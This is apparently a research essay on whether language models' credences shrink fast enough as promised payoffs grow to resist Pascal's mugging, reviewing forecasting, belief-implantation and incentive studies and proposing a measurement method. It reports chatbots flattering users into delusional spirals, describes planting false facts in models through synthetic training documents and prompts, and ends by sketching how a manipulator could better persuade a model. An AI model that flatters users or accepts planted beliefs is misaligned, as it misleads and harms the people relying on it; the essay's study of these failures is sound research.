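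Without training, when the models gave only a probability and a decision, between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. The probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence about the student stayed the same. The typical shift was 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random sampling.

The researchers then trained each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities implied, and the shift fell to between 2 and 12 points. Among models trained to write out the calculation, the three best contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs were described in a familiar way. Models did worse with unfamiliar descriptions. Those trained to answer without a calculation still made errors in 16% to 43% of cases when a whole type of description was new to them.

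For Pascal's mugging, the direction of the shift in the untrained models matters more than its size. A model whose probabilities fall as the stakes rise has something like a leverage penalty, while a model whose probabilities rise with the stakes is easier to exploit. The study measured the absolute size of the shift, so its results don't show which way the probabilities moved.

The training rewards a model for keeping its probability fixed while the payoffs change. This is correct for the student, whose chance of dropping out doesn't depend on the payoffs. But a mugger's payoff is part of his claim, and a larger payoff can make the claim less believable. If a model also kept its probability fixed when a mugger raised the payoff, its α would be zero and it would maximise expected utility, as Pascal does in Bostrom's story when he hands over his wallet. The experiments don't test whether models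 do this.

### How good the forecasts are

Language models' stated probabilities are now very good on ordinary questions about the future. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, July 2026).

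A language model that forecasts well may still bet badly. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models give probabilities and place virtual bets on all 104 matches of the tournament. The models made similar predictions but differed sharply in betting discipline.

### One in a million

We can learn little from these results about credences of one in a million or less, partly because models rarely write such numbers. Barkan and colleagues asked for percentages between 0% and 100%. In the October 2026 training study, the probabilities that models gave without reasoning clustered on a coarse grid, and about half of repeated answers were identical. If a model writes only whole percentages, rounding determines its decision about a one-in-a-million claim. It must write either 0%, which no payoff can outweigh, or at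 least 1%, which a mugger can exploit with a very modest promise.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* newsletter, most winning forecasting bots adjust their models' probabilities afterwards and keep them between a minimum and a maximum. This is sensible in a tournament, where a single confident mistake can greatly lower a bot's score. But if a claim with one chance in a thousand and a claim with one in 3^^^3 both fall below the minimum, they get the same recorded forecast, which therefore contains no information about α.

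There are also too few questions to test very small probabilities. Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. Even if a bot had given one chance in a million to each of 297 independent events and none had happened, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a million in the same way would take about three million questions.

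Even with plenty of questions, scoring rules barely penalise errors at this scale. The table shows the average extra penalty for several wrong forecasts of an event whose true probability is one in a million. It covers two common rules: the Brier score, which squares the forecast's error, and the log score, measured in bits. The last column gives the number of promised lives at which an agent using the forecast should hand over five dollars.

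| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty (bits) | Lives needed to justify $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.0014 | 1 |
| One in a million (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 10^(−12) | 0.0000085 | 1 million |
| One in a trillion | 10^(−12) | 0.000018 | 1 billion |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes the last three forecasts, though they lead to very different decisions about a mugger. The log score penalises the one-in-a-billion forecaster by about ten extra bits when the event happens, but it happens only once in a million questions on average. For the same reason, low training loss barely constrains a model's tiny probabilities.

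The decision experiments don't reach this range either. The largest penalty in Wang and colleagues' study tests whether a model distinguishes a 1% chance of error from a larger one, and the lowest threshold in the training study is 9.1%. Testing a credence of one in a million through choices would require payoffs that differ by a factor of about a million, and a model might refuse such a bet because of its utilities instead of its credence.

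A researcher can check some of a model's small probabilities against known answers. For example, the chance of twenty heads in a row from a fair coin is about one in a million, and the chance of forty is about one in a trillion. A correct answer shows that the model can do the arithmetic. There is no agreed probability that a stranger who claims magic powers is telling the truth, but a researcher can still vary the number of lives at stake and see whether the model's probabilities and choices change together.

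## How language models treat fantastical claims and growing payoffs

The mugger claims to have magic powers and names an enormous payoff. Researchers have tested how language models treat unlikely and impossible events, but the tests rarely include a number. There is therefore much more evidence about how much credence models give fantastical claims than about how that credence changes as the payoff grows.

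### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) compared how people and language models treat impossible and nonsensical events. They wrote 70 sets of phrases like chilling a drink using ice (ordinary), snow (unusual), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsensical). People rated how likely each event was from 0 to 100, and their ratings for impossible and nonsensical events were close to zero and statistically indistinguishable. But five language models, with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, gave clearly different token probabilities to the two kinds of phrase.

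Neither event can happen, so the gap in token probability reflects how people write rather than how likely the events are. The human ratings are also limited, because a scale from 0 to 100 can't separate one chance in a million from one in a googol, and α depends on such differences.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for a better measure inside the models. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as improbable and impossible, and recorded a model's internal activity at each sentence's final full stop. The average difference between the paired recordings gave them a direction from one category to the other. They classified a new pair by checking which sentence lay further along that direction. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat token probability on every distinction they tested. It also worked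 on sentences designed to mislead, such as "The laptop bought the teacher."

One of their examples comes close to varying the size of a claim. They predicted what share of people would call an event possible, first from the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and then from its token probabilities.

| Someone is about to stay awake for | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from token probability | People who said "possible" |
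|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The prediction from internal activity falls as the claimed time awake grows, while the prediction from token probability barely changes. These percentages are shares of people choosing the word "possible", which level off near zero. If they were credences, α would be about 0.15 for the model's internal activity and 0.33 for people, since five years is about 8,800 times as long as five hours. A sensible credence would fall much faster than either column, because nobody can stay awake for five years.

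These results suggest that models rank events by plausibility fairly consistently, since a direction found with one set of sentences also works on others. A prior needs a stable ranking, but α depends on the ratios between probabilities. A model could rank a promise of a billion lives below a promise of a thousand whether it considered the larger promise half as likely or a trillion times less likely. The mugger's claim also lies near the boundary between improbable and impossible, which was the last distinction to emerge in a model that Lepori and colleagues followed through training.

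### Planting false facts

A reasoner with a stable prior should need more evidence to accept a less plausible claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something similar by training Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible news to technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and obvious falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

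After this training, the model used most of the claims in practical tasks and defended them through four rounds of counterarguments from a second model. It abandoned obvious falsehoods more easily. The model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity applied the law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that contained it, so no single credence in the law explains both answers.

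The amount of training needed depended on plausibility. Most claims took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, while the obvious falsehoods kept benefiting from more. This only loosely resembles Bayes' rule. A reasoner who treated the 40,000 documents as independent, and considered each only 1% more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, would multiply the odds by about 10^173. That is enough to establish even the 400-bit claim from earlier, which starts at about 4 in 10^121. A careful reasoner would notice that the documents all repeat one story and count them as far less evidence.

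Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which claims would take hold. They asked the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, and measured the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. The ratings were weak predictors, while the probabilities accounted for around 60% of the variation on most measures. In this experiment, the token probability of a short answer behaved more like a prior than the model's stated plausibility rating did.

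### Claims in a prompt

A mugger can't retrain the model, so he can only persuade it through the prompt. Slocum and colleagues also tested prompting, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts for each false claim. The model used the claims in its work but often abandoned them when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, stated a false fact in a labelled field of the prompt. Their original model, Qwen3-8B, presented the fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. When it went along with a stated fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that the activity makes more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output far more often when the prompt contained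 a false fact than when it contained none.

Slocum and colleagues' probes, by contrast, had classified most claims from persuasive prompts as true. The two teams used different models and instruments, and an optimised prompt is much more persuasive than a bare statement. An eloquent mugger might therefore change how a model internally represents his claim, even if a blunt one couldn't.

Training can make even a bare statement persuasive. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in the labelled field. With ten thousand training facts, the rate on facts the model had never seen rose from 9% to 86%, and the lens no longer showed more words for falsity than it did for true facts. In Bayesian terms, the training seems to have made the field a trusted source without changing the prior probability of any particular fact.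 A model's response to a mugger may similarly depend on how much training has taught it to trust users, so two models with identical credences in magic could respond differently.

The same paper gives a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its credence. The researchers hoped to use their method in safety tests by making a model accept a false scenario and watching what it did. Their preliminary attempts failed because small models often already acted as though the scenarios in ordinary prompts were real. A model that internally represents the mugger's story as false might therefore still pay him.

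### Surprising news

Models also encounter true claims that look false, because the world keeps changing after their training data end. Slocum and colleagues mention this in a footnote about their plausible but false news items. They chose surprising events from after the model's cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and created false versions in which these events hadn't happened. The original model often favored the false versions, which were more plausible in advance. It also declined about half of the open-ended questions, usually because the events came after its cutoff. There doesn't seem to be a dedicated study of how often models reject true but surprising news.

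It is reasonable to give such news a low probability before seeing any evidence. But if a model gives an event a 2% chance and then reads a report that is a thousand times more likely if the event happened, its credence should rise to about 95%. If its credence stays low, the mistake is giving the report too little weight, not starting at 2%. A test of a model's prior therefore has to separate its initial credence from its response to evidence. The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's example of a listener who sees the sky torn open.

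*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) provides some related data. The researchers chose eight events about which a model had no reliable knowledge, then asked it to judge AI-generated false claims about them and name the basis for each verdict. The model cited general knowledge for 122 of the 240 false claims in the main evaluation and no reliable basis for 108. It cited a resemblance to known conspiracy theories for only nine, and a specific fact it remembered for one.

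A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, so these labels are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, they matter for α, because general knowledge is a reason to doubt magic powers no matter what number the stranger names. A credence based only on general knowledge would therefore be low and have an α of zero.

### Grand claims in long conversations

Some chatbots have endorsed fantastical claims for months. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who reported psychological harm. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and four came to feel they had supernatural powers. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot described a user's idea as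 the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

These figures don't show how often this happens to ordinary users, because the researchers looked for people whom chatbots had harmed. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Another language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority human label for about 78% of the messages in a checked sample.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports almost 300 documented cases of delusional spiraling. In its formal model, sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, leads even a perfectly rational user to outlandish beliefs. A sycophant's agreement is weak evidence. For example, if a chatbot agrees with 90% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones, its agreement should raise a user's odds that an idea is good by only an eighth.

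For the same reason, the chatbot's praise reveals little about its credence. A model that calls a theory historic might give it one chance in a million if asked in a new conversation. A researcher could check this by asking for the theory's probability in both conversations. If the answers differed, either the model's credence depends on the conversation or its praise doesn't express a credence. In both cases, a value of α measured with short prompts might not apply to a mugger who has been chatting with the model for weeks.

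### A game with an infinite expected value

No published experiment appears to have measured α by giving a model the same mugger's claim at different sizes. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that vary a payoff while stating its probability, or that vary what the model is promised and measure its performance.

In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each ending adds a dollar to the expected value (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4), so the total is infinite, yet people usually offer only a small sum to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite amount, and the median bid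 was $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 did, and the median was $20.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 flips, which reduces the expected value from infinity to $21. A player should offer no more than before, because the limit only removes the biggest prizes. But at a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models now bid the expected value. So at least 12 models bid $10 or less for the full game and $21 for the limited one. No utility function that increases with money can produce both bids, whether or not it has an upper limit.

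In another version, the models had $10,000 to spend on 100 games at a fixed price. Between 13 and 15 models, depending on the temperature, bid $100 per game, enough to use the whole budget.

Huang and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned versions bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, but they responded to changes in the game in the same pattern as before in 30 of 42. A model can therefore learn to give answers that look cautious without learning a consistent attitude to risk.

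All the probabilities in the game are given, so it tests how models choose, not what their priors are. It does give some indication of when they multiply probabilities by payoffs. Most models gave a modest number, as people do, when the expected value was infinite, but they gave the expected value itself when the game was limited and it came to $21. A mugger's offer involves one credence and one payoff, so in this respect it is more like the limited game. The models had to answer with only a number, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, and they might behave differently if they could work through the problem.

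The size of the numbers can also affect a model's choices when it shouldn't. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Cooperation still changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. So if a model becomes less willing to pay as a mugger names larger numbers, its credence in the mugger's claim may not have changed.

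### Tips, threats and lives saved

Some users promise chatbots a tip for a good answer. The model can't receive the money, so this is a small, mundane version of the mugger's promise. Salinas and Morstatter tested four tip sizes on 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and answering questions about a passage, in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

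| Promised tip | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| $1 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

A larger tip made almost no difference to ChatGPT and usually made the Llama models worse. Starting the prompt with "Howdy!", which offers no reward, also lowered the accuracy of all three Llama models, so the decline may not reflect growing disbelief, even though a $1,000 tip for spotting sarcasm is hard to believe. These models are also now very old.

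Language models may respond differently to threats than to promises. According to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), threatening to take money away increased both effort and performance more than promising an equal gain, for every model tested except Llama 3. Other ways of motivating the models had mixed effects. An experiment on Pascal's mugging should include both Yudkowsky's threat and Bostrom's reward, because a model might respond differently to the two even if it gave them the same credence.

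The most careful test of promised outcomes included saving lives as well as money. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people of one nationality or another. The choices were very consistent, and a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

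The promised outcome made no detectable difference to the models' work. Judges who didn't know which outcome the sponsor had promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time. Simply telling the models how important it was to do well had a large effect, and judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but disbelief alone doesn't explain why they did worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor. Judges preferred the work done under the harmful promise only 40.5% of the time. The models may have given the promise some credence and held back, or the harmful text may have triggered a reluctance learned in training, whether or not they believed the sponsor. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a model's choices between hypothetical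 outcomes can be a poor predictor of what it does when someone promises those outcomes.

### Picking a number

A forum user described an informal test in which they asked models to pick a number, told them that higher numbers saved more lives, and asked them to pick again. Believing the claim had no downside. The user considered 100 the only appropriate answer, but ChatGPT chose a negative number, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't choose 100 either. A few chats can't establish how often models do this.

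The example is still useful because low credence can't explain these choices. Picking 100 requires no sacrifice, so even one chance in a googol that the claim is true is a reason to pick it, unless the opposite claim is about as likely. A commenter suggested that it might be, since someone who plays games with people's lives could also be lying about which numbers save them. When the user asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the scenario in general terms, it said instead that an AI that immediately switched to 100 would be easier to exploit.

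### How to measure α

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could write one claim, such as "I have magic powers, and I will save N lives if you give me five dollars", and vary only N, using ten, a thousand, a million, a trillion and 3^^^3. The model would state its credence in each version in a separate conversation, as a power of ten to avoid rounding to whole percentages.

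Suppose a model assigns a credence of one in a million to a promise to save ten lives, and one in ten billion to a promise to save a billion lives. The payoff rises by a factor of 10^8 while the credence falls by a factor of 10^4, so α is 4/8, or 0.5.

This method fails at 3^^^3 because a model can't write out in digits a credence small enough to offset a number that large. The researcher could instead ask whether the claim is more or less likely than one chance in N, which works for any N. If α is above 1, the model should answer "less" for every large N. If α is below 1, it should switch to "more" as N grows. For the model in the example, the switch should come at 100 billion lives.

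Different wordings could change a credence by a factor of a hundred. But if each wording is kept the same from ten lives to a trillion, and it shifts the credence by the same factor at every size, α doesn't change. The researcher could estimate α separately for, say, 20 wordings and report how much the estimates vary. This matters when α is close to the threshold, because an α of 0.9 and an α of 1.1 that start from the same credence at ten lives give credences at a trillion lives that differ by a factor of only about 160.

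Several controls would help to explain the result:

- Writing the same number as digits, words and a power of ten would show whether the model is reacting to the length of the text.
- A newspaper report about a man who makes the same claim, but asks the model for nothing, would remove the possible manipulation.
- A disguised version would test for familiarity with the puzzle. For example, an engineer could claim that replacing a five-dollar valve would protect N people in a distant settlement, with no wallet, wizard or simulation in the story.
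- Ordinary questions with a known pattern, such as the chance that an earthquake next year kills more than N people, would show whether the method can detect a decline that really exists.
- A machine with a stated one-in-a-million chance of saving N lives would test whether the model multiplies.

After giving a model the disguised version, the researcher could ask it whether the story resembles a known puzzle. The researcher might also be able to check with a Jacobian lens, by counting words such as "Pascal" and "mugging" in its output, as Sutradhar and Roger did with words for falsity.

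The researcher should also ask how likely paying is to make the difference, not only whether the stranger has powers, and should measure the model's choices separately. In *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, an informal experiment on a personal blog, models estimated an unknown probability fairly well when asked directly, but some of their bets implied very different numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's bets implied much too low a probability. An α calculated from a model's written answers might therefore differ from one calculated from its payments.

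### Why a model might refuse

A model's refusal to pay could have at least five explanations. The table shows what each predicts as N rises and which result would support it. The predictions assume that utility is proportional to the number of lives.

| Explanation | As N rises | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low but steady credence | The model starts to pay | Credence is the same at every size |
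| Credence that falls with the payoff (α of 1 or more) | The model never pays | Credence falls just as fast when nobody asks for money |
| Learned distrust of manipulation | The model never pays | Credence is higher when nobody asks for money |
| Familiarity with the puzzle | The model never pays | The model pays in the disguised version |
| No multiplication | N has no consistent effect | The model ignores N even when the prompt states the probability |

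A low credence that stays the same as the promised payoff grows explains why a model would refuse a small payoff, but not why it would refuse one of 3^^^3. Explaining the second refusal requires another factor, such as bounded utility or a failure to multiply the payoff by its probability.

There is little evidence that language models' credence falls fast enough, as the promised payoff grows, to block Pascal's mugging, and nobody seems to have looked for such a decline. Lepori and colleagues' sleep example suggests that models are sensitive to the size of a claim, but blocking the mugging takes a much steeper decline, like that of a leverage penalty.

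Learned distrust is a more plausible explanation. Developers train models to resist manipulative prompts, and a stranger who offers a miracle for five dollars sounds like a swindler. Claude Opus 4.5's answer about the number game fits this explanation, though it is only one informal report. Distrust could also make a model's credence in the promise fall as the promise grows, because a bigger promise is itself a sign of a swindle. But going from 99.9% to 99.99% sure of a swindle only lowers that credence by a factor of ten, and the mugger can easily multiply his promise by a million.

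Many models are probably familiar with the puzzle too, since people have discussed it online for nearly twenty years. Opper, an AI company, had several models vote on Pascal's original wager. DeepSeek V4 Pro first accepted the argument, then changed its vote after other models raised the standard objection that a rival god might punish belief in the wrong god. That objection doesn't apply to the mugging's finite payoffs, but a model could still repeat it to refuse the mugger, and we could then infer nothing from the refusal about the model's credence in the mugger's claim.

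Models' failure to multiply probabilities by payoffs has the most experimental support, but it depends on the situation. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked highly, and those Wang and colleagues tested largely ignored the size of the penalty for a mistake. But nearly all the models Huang and colleagues tested bid the expected value when the game had a simple, finite expected value. A mugger might therefore be more successful by leaving out the magic and threats, asking the model for a probability, and then showing it the multiplication.
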